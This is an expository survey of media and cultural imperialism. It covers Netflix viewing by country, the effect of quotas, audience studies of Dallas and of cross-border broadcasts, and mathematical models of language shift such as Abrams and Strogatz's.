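A streaming service can carry far more foreign work than a television channel because it does not have to choose one program for each hour. Much listening and viewing is still local. *Social Links vs. Language Barriers* (2024) compared what was trending in different countries on Spotify, YouTube and Netflix and found that most items trended in only one country. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were an exception and shared many items on Spotify, on YouTube and among Netflix series. South Korea also had a relatively large overlap with other countries, but Spotify is a minor service there, and the Koreans who use it may do so for its wider range of Western pop. A global platform's data can therefore make a country's tastes look more global than they are, because people who mainly want local songs may use a local service.

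Similar series tend to be popular on Netflix in countries of the same region. *Global Streams, Local Currents* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared the daily top-ten lists of series in 71 countries from July 2020 to September 2022. It scored each series from ten points for first place to one for tenth, then used the scores to measure how much each pair of countries differed. An algorithm that was not told how many groups to form sorted the countries into three: North America and most of Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and Latin America together with Spain. Only Turkey changed groups between runs. The grouping was far stronger than chance would produce but weak by the usual standards for networks, and Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness to every country being linked with every other. The result fits cultural proximity, but American series scored highest in all three groups.

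American titles are a minority of Netflix's catalog. Amanda Lotz, Oliver Eklund and Stuart Soroka examined its libraries in 17 major markets and found that roughly 40 percent of titles were American, according to *Not all streaming services create content equally*, from Lotz's university, QUT. At about the same time, however, nearly 60 percent of the series on Netflix's global top-ten lists came from the United States, according to The Streamable's *Less than 50% of Netflix’s Content Library is American*. Gracenote's *Global SVOD services are delivering global content experiences* (2026) put the American share at 31.9 percent of Netflix's catalog and 42 percent across five global subscription services, down from 45 percent a year earlier. The number of American titles on those services still rose by 13 percent, but the number from Japan, India and other countries grew faster.

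Non-English titles accounted for 30 percent of Netflix viewing in the first half of 2023, according to Asiae's *"Yeonjin, It's Thanks to You" 'The Glory' Ranks 3rd Globally on Netflix*, and for more than a third in the first half of 2026, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026). English titles made up the remaining just under two thirds, though not all of these are American. The British drama *Adolescence* was the most-watched series in Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025*.

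South Korea is the clearest case of a smaller country reaching a world audience. Advanced Television's *South Korean content is Netflix’s most-watched outside US* (2026) reports an estimate from the research firms Omdia and Digital i that Netflix members watched 12.1 billion hours of Korean titles between April 2025 and March 2026, 44 percent more than Japanese titles and nearly twice the British total. That is about 6 percent of Netflix's viewing, which now runs at about 190 billion hours a year. 최's *전세계 회원 80% K콘텐츠 봤다…넷플릭스 한국 진출 10년의 기록* (2026), a newspaper report on Netflix's ten years in South Korea, states that about 80 percent of members worldwide have watched something Korean. Both figures can be right, since the second includes members who watched only one episode in ten years.

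Lee and colleagues found that Korean series gained a lasting following in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America after *Squid Game* in 2021. Cultural proximity may help explain their success in neighboring countries, but it does little to explain their success in Latin America. Few other countries have had similar success. ContentAsia's *Asia sweeps Netflix non-English global top 10* counted 145 million viewing hours for all the African shows on Netflix's top-ten lists in the first half of 2026. The Korean series *Teach You a Lesson* drew nearly 499 million hours in its first four weeks on the list.

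The national labels are less reliable than they appear. The Korea Times' *'Teach You a Lesson,' 'Agent Kim Reactivated' lead K-dramas on Netflix* (2026) includes the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters* in its account of Korean success. The film is about Korean pop singers, but the American studio Sony Pictures Animation made it in English.

The share of viewing that goes to local titles also varies widely between countries. Digital i's *Unpacking SVOD local content viewing availability* covers Netflix, Disney+, Prime Video and HBO Max in 20 countries from January to September 2025. Local titles took 79.5 percent of viewing in the United States, 62.3 percent in Japan and 56.5 percent in South Korea, but just under 20 percent in Spain and 0.7 percent in the Netherlands. Digital i attributes the Dutch figure to supply, because Dutch titles made up only 0.2 percent of the minutes on offer. In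 the United States, American titles made up 53.7 percent. Dutch titles' share of viewing was therefore more than three times their share of the catalog, compared with about one and a half times for American titles. This suggests that Dutch viewers would watch more local work if these services carried more of it. The figures exclude Dutch broadcasters and their streaming services, which offer much more Dutch work.

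### Who owns the distribution

Korean work can be popular abroad without Korean companies controlling its distribution. Chalaby (2026), in *In pursuit of authenticity*, reports that Amazon, Disney and Netflix took 90 percent of subscription streaming revenue in Europe in 2023 and 85 percent of the viewing time. In Britain in 2024, they accounted for 37 of the 38 minutes the average person spent each day on subscription and advertising-funded streaming. Local services do well in some countries, such as GloboPlay in Brazil and JioHotstar in India, but they seldom lead the market.

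In the invented example, a small country could spend only $60,000 on an hour of drama because only its own viewers paid for it. Netflix has subscribers nearly everywhere and can spread the cost of a Korean or Norwegian series over all of them, so the series can have a budget that its home market would never support. Scale is still an advantage, but the distributor now has it. Chalaby argues that more subscribers in one country pay for more productions there, some of which attract subscribers elsewhere, and that smaller rivals cannot match this cycle. In South Korea, the local services Wavve and Watcha offer more Korean titles than Netflix, but Netflix leads the market by combining enough of them with Hollywood films and Japanese animation.

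The distributor also decides what each viewer sees first. Netflix now groups its members by taste, not by where they live, so a viewer in Lima may receive suggestions based on what people watch in Warsaw, which may help a Polish thriller find an audience in Peru. Chalaby objects that producers asked for authentic local stories end up shaping them for foreigners, because a series earns most when it is also watched abroad. His evidence concerns how Netflix commissions and distributes programs. Viewing totals cannot separate what people would have picked anyway from what they watched because of recommendations. Netflix also says that more than 70 percent of viewing comes from members watching titles from another country, but that includes a Dutch member watching an American film.

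Netflix can distribute a Korean show abroad without owning the rights to it. *Teach You a Lesson* is a Netflix original, while the Korean broadcaster SBS keeps the rights to *My Royal Nemesis*, which drew 15.7 million views, and licenses it to Netflix. The Korea Times sees the success of such licensed shows as a sign that Korean producers need not become mere subcontractors. But they still depend on an American company to reach viewers abroad, and some critics call this kind of dependence platform imperialism.

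### Whether quotas change viewing

Many governments set a minimum share for domestic or regional works. Since 1989, European Union law has called on member states to reserve most broadcasting time for European programs, and a 2018 revision added a requirement that streaming catalogs contain at least 30 percent European works. South Korea has limited the prime-time slots open to foreign programs. It is much less clear whether such rules change what people watch.

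In the 2010 version of their paper, Ferreira and Waldfogel suggested that radio airplay quotas may explain part of the growing preference for domestic music. But countries that adopt quotas may already care more about their own music. Xu and colleagues had no data on regulation, but suspected it was one reason national wealth predicted the American share of airtime over the whole day but not in prime time.

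The invented example shows when a quota on airtime could work. If the small country requires its station to show the local drama, viewing rises from 700,000 homes to 1 million, because viewers prefer the drama and its price had kept it off the air. But the station loses $27,000 an hour, so it has a reason to make something cheaper or to show the local program when few people are watching. Canada had minimum requirements for Canadian programs when Varis studied the Montreal channels in 1983, and he found that private networks tended to replace Canadian programs with imports at peak hours. Where viewers prefer the import itself, a quota can put local programs on the air without attracting many viewers.

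Catalog quotas are weaker still, because a title can be in a catalog without appearing on anyone's home screen. Digital i found that local viewing follows local availability, but this may not show that quotas work. Streaming services also commission more in countries where they have more subscribers, so demand may be driving supply. A convincing test would compare viewing before and after a new rule with viewing over the same period in similar countries that did not adopt it.

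### Why counts cannot show effect

Even a count of hours watched measures only exposure. Comparing countries with more and less exposure does not reveal its effect, because cultural similarity can lead to exposure. Xu and colleagues found that countries with cultures closer to the American one broadcast more American programs. Countries that showed more American television would therefore tend to have values closer to American ones even if the programs had never changed a viewer's mind.

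## Studies of how foreign media affect audiences

Researchers have to study viewers to find out whether foreign programs change them. Some have listened to viewers discuss the programs. Others have compared the opinions of heavy and light viewers, or looked for places where terrain or the late arrival of a transmitter determined who could receive the broadcasts.

### One episode of *Dallas* in fifty living rooms

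In the early 1980s, arguments about American television usually turned to *Dallas*, a serial about a family of Texan oil millionaires. It sold to ninety countries, and in 1983 the French culture minister cited it as the symbol of American media imperialism. In *Once Upon a Time, in Dallas*, Katz and Liebes (1984) pointed out that this charge rests on the assumptions that the program carries an American message, that viewers abroad perceive it, and that viewers in different cultures perceive the same one. Hardly anyone had tested these assumptions, and foreign audiences might have been enjoying the lavish sets and ignoring the plot.

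Elihu Katz and Tamar Liebes asked couples to invite two other couples they were friends with. They assembled about fifty such groups, ten from each of five communities: Israeli Arabs, Jewish immigrants from Morocco, Jews newly arrived from Russia, members of kibbutzim (Israeli collective settlements), and Americans in Los Angeles. The participants were lower-middle class and had a high school education or less. Each group watched an episode in a living room and then talked for about an hour. An observer asked them to retell the story and describe the main characters, and only later asked what impression of America the program gave them.

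The groups understood the plot well, partly because friends filled in what others had missed. When they misread it, they sometimes changed it to fit customs they knew. Sue Ellen Ewing had left her husband, J.R., and taken the baby to a former lover's home, but one Arab group agreed that she had gone back to her father.

They also disagreed about the Ewings' way of life. A religious Moroccan Jew quoted a psalm to explain how fortunate he was to be Jewish, and a kibbutz member said she lived better than those people did, despite their money. But a viewer of North African origin in a semi-rural cooperative said "Money will get you anything," and her friends agreed that everybody wants to be rich.

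Katz and Liebes noted that a theorist of hegemony could treat both envy and pity for the Ewings as support for the theory. On this reading, viewers who envy the Ewings accept the American dream, and those who pity them learn "a message to stay down" and leave power to the unhappy few. But if both reactions confirm the theory, nothing viewers say could count against it, which is the looseness Fejes complained of.

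Liebes and Katz (1986), in *Patterns of Involvement in Television Fiction*, classified everything the groups said. The average group made three remarks connecting *Dallas* to real life for every one about it as a made-up story, including its genre and its techniques for keeping an audience. The topics were similar everywhere, mainly motives and family relations, though only the Americans often talked about business. The groups' interpretations differed much more than the topics did.

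| Community | Why the characters act as they do | Manner of talking about the show |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Irrational drives that go back to childhood | Playful and personal, often critical of the storytelling |
| Kibbutz members | The same | The same |
| Russian immigrants | Their social roles compel them | The most critical, but serious and wary of manipulation |
| Moroccan Jews | The world is a jungle where everyone fends for himself | Serious, with few critical remarks |
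| Israeli Arabs | People are free to resist temptation | Serious, with moral judgments on behalf of "our" society |

These differences undermine the assumption that everyone receives the same message, but they do not show that viewers are unaffected by it. Liebes and Katz described their work as a study of the processes that might lead to effects. They thought that the Arabs and the Moroccans, the groups least able to distance themselves from the show, might be the most open to its influence. But they also gave reasons to doubt this. The Arab groups argued against the show on the basis of their own values, which may have protected them, while the Americans and kibbutz members joked about it and offered no moral resistance.

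The answers also depended on how the subject came up. When the observer asked for the message of *Dallas*, most groups replied that the rich, or the Americans, are unhappy or immoral. The Arab and Moroccan groups gave the most moralistic replies, but in freer conversation they said the show taught that immorality pays. A survey that asked only the formal question would have recorded only their disapproval.

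### Letters from Dutch viewers

Ien Ang, who taught at the University of Amsterdam, collected letters, whereas Katz and Liebes recorded conversations. She placed an advertisement in *Viva*, a Dutch women's magazine, saying that she liked *Dallas* but often got odd reactions, and asking readers why they liked or disliked it. She received 42 replies, only three of them from men, and did not claim that they represented even Dutch women. Emanuel, in *Ien Ang, Watching Dallas*, describes the resulting book as a turning point in media studies, which had mostly examined programs and then began to examine the pleasure people took in them.

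The viewers who wrote to Ang about Dallas knew that life on the Ewings' ranch was a fantasy, but the feeling that happiness never lasts and even a perfect romance will end in tears seemed true to them. Ang called this emotional realism. If she was right, her correspondents were not learning capitalist values from the show. But someone who watches for the quarrels may still pick up ideas about cars and kitchens without mentioning them in a letter.

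Dutch viewers who hated *Dallas* readily called it commercial, shallow and typically American. Many who loved it apologized or explained that they watched it ironically. Ang traced both responses to what she called the ideology of mass culture, the belief, especially common in Europe, that American entertainment is trash and a threat to national culture. On this evidence, *Dallas* was a success in the Netherlands but did not set the standard for good television, because its Dutch viewers judged it, and themselves for watching it, by a European idea of good taste.

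When the show returned in 2012 with some of its old cast, Heesakkers, van Hoof and colleagues (2015) put a similar question to Dutch viewers in *Watching Dallas again 3*. They got 22 usable replies, many from friends and relatives who had watched only because the researchers asked them to, so the sample is weaker than Ang's. One woman wrote, "In the past you watched it because there was nothing else on TV," and added that there was now too much else on. The Netherlands had two channels when the original arrived and, thirty years later, more than 25. Some of the enthusiasm Ang set out to explain may have come from the lack of alternatives.

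### Schiller's reply

*The New York Times* gave Liebes's findings half a page and presented them as a contribution to the debate over American cultural imperialism. *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory* treats such research as having disproved the assumption that viewers adopt the values of imported programs, and quotes Schiller's responses from 1989 and 1991.

Schiller remarked that producers of American television must have been delighted to hear that each audience makes its own message, and asked who had ever claimed that one simple American message imposes itself on everybody in the same way. As in his 1979 essay, he saw no point in looking for the effect of a single program. He thought people absorb an outlook over years, such as a readiness to seek satisfaction in buying things, even if no character ever states it. He also doubted that a researcher could trace a reaction to its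 source, because what someone says about *Dallas* may come from "half-forgotten images from a dozen peripheral encounters in the cultural supermarket."

Schiller's *Not yet the post‐imperialist era* (1991) describes that supermarket as a total package of film, television, music, sports, theme parks and shopping malls, delivered worldwide by a few very large media companies. By then he thought that American power over culture had largely given way to that of transnational corporations.

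His reply is a fair criticism of the *Dallas* studies. Nobody measured the viewers' values before and after the program, and one evening is a poor test of a process that takes decades. Katz and Liebes had also warned against generalizing from *Dallas* to other American programs. But the reply makes his own thesis harder to support. If researchers cannot separate the influence of the media from everything else, they can neither confirm nor rule out that influence. His position would be testable if two similar populations lived for years, one with the package and the other without all or a large part of it.

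### The size of the correlations

From the 1960s, many governments feared that foreign satellites would broadcast programs directly into their citizens' homes, and in 1982 the United Nations General Assembly adopted principles that required the receiving country's prior consent. In *Analyzing the International Direct Broadcast Satellites Debate*, Elasmar (1993) examined whether research justified this fear. He found more than sixty critical essays on foreign television but only 28 studies that had collected quantitative data on audiences, from nearly thirty years of work in nineteen countries.

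Even those 28 had serious weaknesses. Nine did not measure how much foreign television people watched and assumed exposure because the programs were on the air. Seventeen studied only students. Twenty-six questioned people only once, so they could not observe whether anyone changed. Only fifteen reported how strong the relationship was, twelve of them as correlations.

| Outcome | Studies reporting correlations | Lowest to highest |
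|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | 8 | −0.23 to 0.48 |
| Values | 5 | −0.18 to 0.33 |
| Knowledge of other countries | 2 | 0.17 to 0.40 |
| Buying habits | 1 | −0.40 to 0.50, depending on whose goods |

A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1. If the correlation between watching American television and admiring America is 0.1, and both follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people who watch more than the typical viewer will admire America more than the typical person does, compared with about 47 of every 100 who watch less. Guessing a person's opinion from their viewing habits would then be only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin. With a correlation of 0.3 the figures are about 60 and 40, and with 0.5 they are about 67 and 33.

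Small samples make the extreme correlations in the table less impressive. In a sample of 100 people, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.1 in either direction and occasionally one of 0.2, so a study that reports a dozen correlations will usually have a few that look interesting. But if people recall their viewing badly and the questions about values are vague, the measured correlation will be lower than the true one. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, where 1 is perfect, a true correlation of 0.17 will appear as about 0.10.

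The results for knowledge are the most consistent. In a study of 414 people in rural Minnesota who could watch Canadian television, those who watched more of it knew more about Canada (correlations of 0.22 to 0.40). Their attitudes toward Canada were hardly related to their viewing, and the slight relationship was negative.

Only one of these studies, a survey of 96 people in Belize, measured what people bought. Those who watched more American television bought more American products and fewer Central American ones, while those who watched more Mexican television did the reverse. Television may have caused this pattern, but it would also appear if some Belizeans already felt drawn to the United States and others to their Spanish-speaking neighbors, and chose both programs and products to match. A second survey in Belize linked watching American programs to wanting to emigrate to the United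 States, but people who already wanted to move there may have watched for that reason.

Elasmar thought the overall relationship was weak, but he called even that judgment speculation because the studies differed too much to combine by eye. He and the methodologist John Hunter then pooled the results statistically in a meta-analysis. According to White's review, it covered 177 studies from 1965 to 1994, only 11 percent of which used cultural imperialism as their theory. Elasmar and Hunter concluded that the effects were very weak, and suggested that even these might come from some other characteristic of the viewers that led them to seek out foreign programs. Elasmar later argued in *The Impact of International Television*, a collection he edited, that researchers should stop assuming strong and uniform effects.

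The "very weak" effect of foreign programs may be no weaker than the effect of television in general, though studies of foreign programs measure a wider range of outcomes. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied whether heavy viewers of any television, domestic or foreign, come to see the world as television portrays it. The average correlation between viewing and holding such views is about 0.11.

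*Opinion Formation and Issue Framing Effects of Russian News in Kyrgyzstan* reports on a nationally representative 2015 survey in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic where Russian news is widely available. The effects were modest and depended on how prominent and familiar the issue was. Even in a country where influence ought to be easy to find, Russian broadcasts were a less reliable instrument of soft power than people commonly suppose.

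Correlations across individuals can still miss a large effect. In a hypothetical country, 20 people in 100 want a car before foreign television arrives. Ten years later, 60 in 100 heavy viewers want one, and so do 55 in 100 light viewers, who have heard about cars from their neighbors. A survey would then find a gap of only five points, or a correlation of about 0.05, although television has nearly tripled the number of people who want cars. This is the strongest version of Schiller's objection, and addressing it requires comparing whole places that did and did not receive the programs.

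### Places with and without a signal

Divided Germany allowed such a comparison. Most East Germans could pick up West German television, but distance and hills kept the signal from the area around Dresden and from part of the northeast. East Germans nicknamed the Dresden area the "valley of the clueless." Its residents went without Western television because they could not receive it, so their lack of exposure is weak evidence of their tastes.

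In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (2016), Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni used this accident to compare what households in the two kinds of region bought after reunification, when Western goods became available to all of them. Households that had been able to watch Western channels did not spend more overall, but they spent more on the types of goods that those channels had advertised heavily before 1990. By 1998 the difference had disappeared.

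This is good evidence that foreign television can shape tastes, since it is hard to see why else the reach of a transmitter would predict which products people prefer. But total consumption was unchanged, which counts against the idea that Western broadcasts made East Germans into bigger consumers. It is unclear why the difference in preferences later disappeared. The effect of the old advertisements may have worn off, or people around Dresden, who by then had the same channels and shops as everyone else, may have caught up. In the second case, the influence would not have faded, but there would no longer be an unexposed group to compare against. Germany is also an unusual place to study foreign influence, because the broadcasts were in the viewers' own language and came from people many of them regarded as fellow countrymen.

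Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), used the same gap in reception to study whether Western television turned East Germans against communism. Those who could watch it were more satisfied with life under their government than those who could not. Kern and Hainmueller argued that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life in East Germany easier to bear.

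In Croatia, Serbian public radio made listeners more hostile to Serbs. The two countries fought a war in the early 1990s, and the radio, though meant for listeners in Serbia, still reaches some Croatian villages. Stefano DellaVigna, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues studied these villages in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014). Many Croats listened wherever they could get the signal, mostly for nonpolitical content. Villages with reception gave more votes to extreme nationalist Croatian parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti than similar villages without it. Playing Serbian radio to Croats in a laboratory experiment also made them more hostile to Serbs.

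Villages near a border may differ in other ways, such as in what they suffered during the war, so it matters that the laboratory study, which has different weaknesses, gave the same result. The Croatian listeners chose the programs and enjoyed them, but came away liking the source less. A theory of dominance would not predict this reaction, and it cannot be detected from audience figures.

The best-known study of television reaching a new population comes from Fiji. Anne Becker, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, and her colleagues surveyed ethnic Fijian schoolgirls in one district in 1995, soon after television arrived there, and girls of the same age in 1998. *Eating behaviours and attitudes following prolonged exposure to television among ethnic Fijian adolescent girls* (2002) reports that signs of disordered eating had become markedly more common. Fijians had traditionally admired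 large, robust bodies. In interviews, some girls said they wanted to look like the characters on television, and some connected being thin with getting a job.

Unlike the German and Croatian studies, this one had no comparison group. Without data from a similar district that still lacked television, Becker and colleagues could not separate the effect of its arrival from the effects of other changes in Fiji over those three years. Their samples were small, and they surveyed different girls in 1995 and 1998. The questionnaire screens for problems but does not diagnose illness. The interviews make the link to television more believable, since the girls themselves brought up the characters, but people are not always right about what influenced them. The study gives strong reason to suspect that television affected how girls saw their bodies.

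In *Exposure to foreign media and changes in cultural traits* (2010), Anne-Célia Disdier, Keith Head and Thierry Mayer used French birth records to estimate how far foreign films, television and songs had influenced the names that parents gave their babies. Almost every family has to choose names, and choosing a different one costs nothing. They found an influence, but calculated that without foreign media only a small minority of babies would have had different names. The calculation depends on their statistical model of how parents choose, because no accident of geography left some French parents without foreign media as a comparison group. Names are only one custom, and people may keep traditional names while changing how they eat, dress and talk.

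### Why the methods disagree

The surveys produce averages close to zero, while the comparisons between places find definite changes, partly because they measure different things. Surveys usually asked about broad matters, such as a respondent's values or opinion of Americans. Bursztyn and Cantoni looked at the goods that the channels had advertised, and DellaVigna and colleagues looked at hostility between two nations that had recently been at war. Foreign media seem to have clearer effects on specific things close to their content than on people's general outlook. The Minnesotans who learned about Canada without coming to like it more also fit this pattern.

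Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Suppose a foreign serial moves 20 viewers in 100 toward the values it portrays and 20 away from them by the same amount. The average change is zero, although 40 of the 100 have changed. Something like this could have happened among the Israeli viewers, where one group admired the Ewings' money and another thanked God for being different. In the Croatian villages, the reaction against the source was strong enough to affect votes.

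The interviews and the natural experiments give conflicting evidence about how well people can protect themselves from a program's influence. Katz and Liebes took the lively arguments in their groups as a sign that viewers negotiate with a program rather than simply absorb it. Yet the Croats who tuned in to Serbian radio were just as free to interpret what they heard, and listening still changed them. People can interpret a program in their own way and still be influenced by it, and interviews cannot record an influence that the speaker has not noticed.

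These studies support a weaker claim about effects than Beltrán's definition requires. Foreign broadcasts have changed what some people buy, know and vote for, and probably how some girls judge their bodies. None of the studies shows a population exchanging its beliefs and style of life for those of the country that supplied the programs, and in Croatia the broadcasts moved people in the opposite direction. Schiller's idea of a lifetime spent inside the whole package remains largely untested, and it is getting harder to test because the comparison needs people the package has not reached.

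## Records and models of how dominant languages spread

Studies of foreign television seldom showed that it changed how people lived. A change of language is easier to trace, because some censuses have recorded what people speak since the nineteenth century. Linguists call it language shift when people abandon the language they inherited for another. According to *Language Shift or Maintenance?* (2025), a study of Tibetans in Saudi Arabia, shift does not always end in the death of a language. If every Tibetan family there switched to Arabic, Tibetan would still be spoken elsewhere.

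### From conquest to the kitchen table

Conquest alone seldom replaces a language. The Normans conquered England, but their descendants ended up speaking English. Mufwene argues in *Colonization, Globalization, and the Future of Languages in the Twenty-First Century* that the kind of colony mattered more. At trading posts such as those on the West African coast, new mixed languages called pidgins developed alongside the existing ones. In most of colonial Africa and Asia, Europeans ruled without settling in large numbers, and their languages remained confined to a small elite. The greatest language losses occurred in settlement colonies such as North America and Australia, where newcomers built an economy that everyone else eventually had to work in. Native Americans lost languages to disease, war and forced relocation, and later to the need for jobs. Enslaved Africans had lost theirs earlier,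 and most German, Italian and Swedish immigrants to North America gave theirs up too.

Mufwene, a linguist at the University of Chicago, thinks the spread of a language depends more on what it lets people earn than on the power behind it. In Taiwan, Chinese has endangered the older Formosan languages because people there do business in Chinese, while few Taiwanese speak English. Many African languages have recently lost speakers to other African languages that offered a more secure living. But *The role of colonial languages in language endangerment in Africa* attributes part of the loss to the pressure to build a nation state on the Western model, with one unifying language. Both accounts can be true, since a government may adopt the colonial idea of a single national language and then choose an African one.

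The last step in the spread of a dominant language usually happens at home. Suppose a Peruvian farmer who speaks only Quechua sends his daughter to a school that teaches in Spanish. She finds work in town, speaks both languages, and talks to her son in Spanish to make school easier for him. The boy cannot talk to his grandfather, even though nobody in the family has forgotten a language. Schooling, jobs and prestige all influence the mother's decision, but a census would record only the result.

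### Whether English spread by design

In his 1992 book *Linguistic Imperialism*, Robert Phillipson made the best-known case that English spread as an instrument of power. His central concept is linguicism, a term that the linguist Tove Skutnabb-Kangas modeled on "racism". It covers the ideas, institutions and practices that justify and reproduce an unequal division of power and resources between groups defined by their language. Linguicism can occur without a ban on anything. For example, Phillipson regards the European Union's habit of leaving the choice among its 24 official languages to the market as covert linguicism, because the market favors English.

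Phillipson (2017), in *Myths and Realities of 'Global' English*, also points to deliberate planning in the spread of English. In 1934 the Carnegie Foundation sponsored a conference in New York on English as a world language, and American money supported this work on both sides of the Atlantic in the 1930s and again in the 1950s, when English teaching became a profession. At Harvard in 1943, Winston Churchill proposed spreading the common language of Britain and America worldwide and predicted that "the empires of the future are the empires of the mind." Phillipson objects when English takes over functions that the national language used to serve, such as university teaching, which he calls dispossession. He does not object to people learning English in addition to their own language.

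The record shows that influential people wanted English to spread and paid to promote it, but not how much of the spread they caused, because parents may have wanted English for their children's careers even without subsidized textbooks.

The linguist Janina Brutt-Griffler replied that this account treats learners as passive. She studied records of British colonial policy from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century and found that officials mostly tried to limit access to English. They taught the majority in local languages and kept English for an elite, partly to control the working classes. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, they created a new national language. She argued that colonized peoples took up English largely for their own purposes, including the struggle against the empire, and changed it in the process. The Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe wrote that English could carry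 the weight of his African experience, but that it would have to be "a new English."

This is good evidence against the idea that the British Empire forced English on its subjects. It weakens Phillipson's argument less, because his evidence of deliberate promotion comes mostly from the 1930s and later. Rationing a language is also a use of power. If the civil service works in English and few schools teach it, the shortage makes English more valuable, and people who struggle to learn it are choosing among options set by the colonial government.

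### A model of two competing languages

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, reduced the competition between languages to one equation. They assumed a population in which everyone speaks exactly one of two languages, X or Y, and anyone may meet anyone else. A share *x* speaks X, and 1 − *x* speaks Y. The relative status of X, meaning the social and economic opportunities it gives its speakers, is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the status of Y is 1 − *s*.

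In each unit of time, a speaker of Y switches to X with probability *c* times *xᵃ* times *s*. A speaker of X switches to Y with probability *c* times (1 − *x*)*ᵃ* times (1 − *s*). The constant *c* sets the speed, and the exponent *a* sets how strongly the number of speakers affects a language's appeal. The share of X speakers therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = c [ (1 − x) · xᵃ · s − x · (1 − x)ᵃ · (1 − s) ]

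where the first term counts people joining X and the second counts people leaving it. Nothing changes if everyone already speaks the same language. Otherwise, the two terms balance only where

x / (1 − x) = ((1 − s) / s)^(1 / (a − 1))

Suppose X has the higher status, with *s* = 0.6, and *a* is 1.31, the average in Abrams and Strogatz's fits. The right-hand side is then two thirds raised to the power 3.23, or about 0.27, so *x* is 0.27 divided by 1.27, or about 0.21. The two languages therefore balance when about 21 percent of people speak X, but this balance is unstable. If *c* is 1 and 10 percent of people speak X, about 26 people in every 1,000 join X in each unit of time and 35 leave it, so X dies out despite its higher status. If 30 percent speak X, about 87 join and 75 leave. X then grows, which makes it more attractive, until everyone speaks it.

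The result depends on *a* being greater than 1, which means that a small language's appeal is less than proportional to its size. If *a* is 1, there is no tipping point and the higher-status language always replaces the other. If *a* is below 1, a small language's appeal is more than proportional to its size, and both languages survive.

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to the numbers of speakers of endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. To their surprise, *a* was roughly constant across cultures, at 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the examples they plotted, Scottish Gaelic, Quechua and Welsh, the status of the declining language ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, so its rival's ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. Putting these values into the formula gives the share of the population that the rival needs in order to take over.

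| Status of the stronger language | a = 1.06 | a = 1.31 | a = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 6% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 21% | 33% |
| 0.74 | almost none | 3% | 13% |

If the stronger language has a status of 0.60, lowering *a* by one standard deviation, from 1.31 to 1.06, moves the tipping point from about 21 percent of the population to 0.1 percent. The 21 percent figure therefore illustrates how the model works and should not be used as a warning level for a real country.

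The close fit to the records is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each curve had four adjustable numbers (*c*, *s*, *a* and the starting share), which makes a smooth decline easy to match. Where Abrams and Strogatz lacked a series of censuses, they estimated earlier shares of speakers from speakers' ages in a single census, and for Quechua they used the share of Catholic masses offered in the language. They also inferred status from the decline itself, without measuring wages or job openings, so low status in their model cannot explain why a language is losing speakers.

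### Bilinguals and later models

The equation leaves out people who speak both languages, such as the mother in the Peruvian example. Abrams and Strogatz thought most bilingual societies had formed recently, when separate monolingual communities began to mix. They expected one language to replace the other unless a government intervened, and cited Quebec, where policy, education and advertising had raised the status of French. When they let a declining language's status rise in response, their model settled into lasting coexistence.

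Mira and Paredes, in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, found that two languages can also both survive if they are similar enough. In Galicia, in northwestern Spain, most people speak both Galician and Castilian, and someone who knows only one can hold a limited conversation with someone who knows only the other. Their model adds a bilingual group and a number for how similar the languages are. Below a certain similarity, the lower-status language dies out. Above it, the bilingual group and both single-language groups survive.

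In *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies*, Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco (2021) assumed that bilinguals rarely forget a language, and that languages disappear mainly when bilingual parents pass on only one. Their model also let bilinguals prefer one language in daily use, so a lower-status language could survive in a small community that liked speaking it. Using commuting data from Belgium, they simulated the border between Dutch and French. Making the other language easier to learn did not always help the two languages coexist, because bilingualism could spread across the border and then give way to a single language. When they made learning easier and later restored the original difficulty, a border formed again in a different place. If real societies behave this way, governments cannot undo the effects of a language policy just by reversing it.

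Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined statistically the claim that bilingualism protects minority languages. In *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism*, they fitted models with and without bilinguals to six cases, including Welsh, Gaelic, Catalan and Spanish in the United States. In five of the six, the estimated rate of switching directly from the minority language to the majority one was lower in the model with bilinguals. For Gaelic, the rate was 0.011 with bilinguals and 0.150 without. Part of this difference arises because, in the model without bilinguals, Yang and colleagues counted each bilingual as half a speaker of each language, so a family that moved from Gaelic to English by first speaking both had to appear as a direct switch. A real test would compare similar communities with different numbers of bilinguals.

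De Silva, Parshad and colleagues (2020) asked whether the language with more status must win. In *The "higher" status language doesn't always win*, they used Indian census figures for people who speak both Hindi and English and people who speak only Hindi.

| Year | Hindi and English | Hindi only | Bilingual share of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 3.3 million | 130 million | 2.5% |
| 1991 | 29 million | 301 million | 8.8% |
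| 2011 | 32 million | 496 million | 6.1% |

English seemed to be spreading in India until 1991, and older models fitted the data well. Then the number of Hindi-English bilinguals leveled off. De Silva and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost of English-language schools, which are mostly in cities, and to the growth of Hindi newspapers and television. Their conclusion that Hindi outcompeted English overstates the result, because the bilinguals still spoke Hindi and the Hindi-only group could grow through births without drawing speakers from other groups. The figures show that a prestigious language can stop gaining speakers when most people cannot afford to learn it.

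### Contact, roads and schooling

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) tested 51 possible predictors of language loss across 6,511 languages, more than 90 percent of those spoken today. They graded each language by whether children still learn it, and accounted for the tendency of neighboring and related languages to have similar levels of endangerment. They found that 37 percent of the languages were at least threatened, meaning that they were losing first-language speakers.

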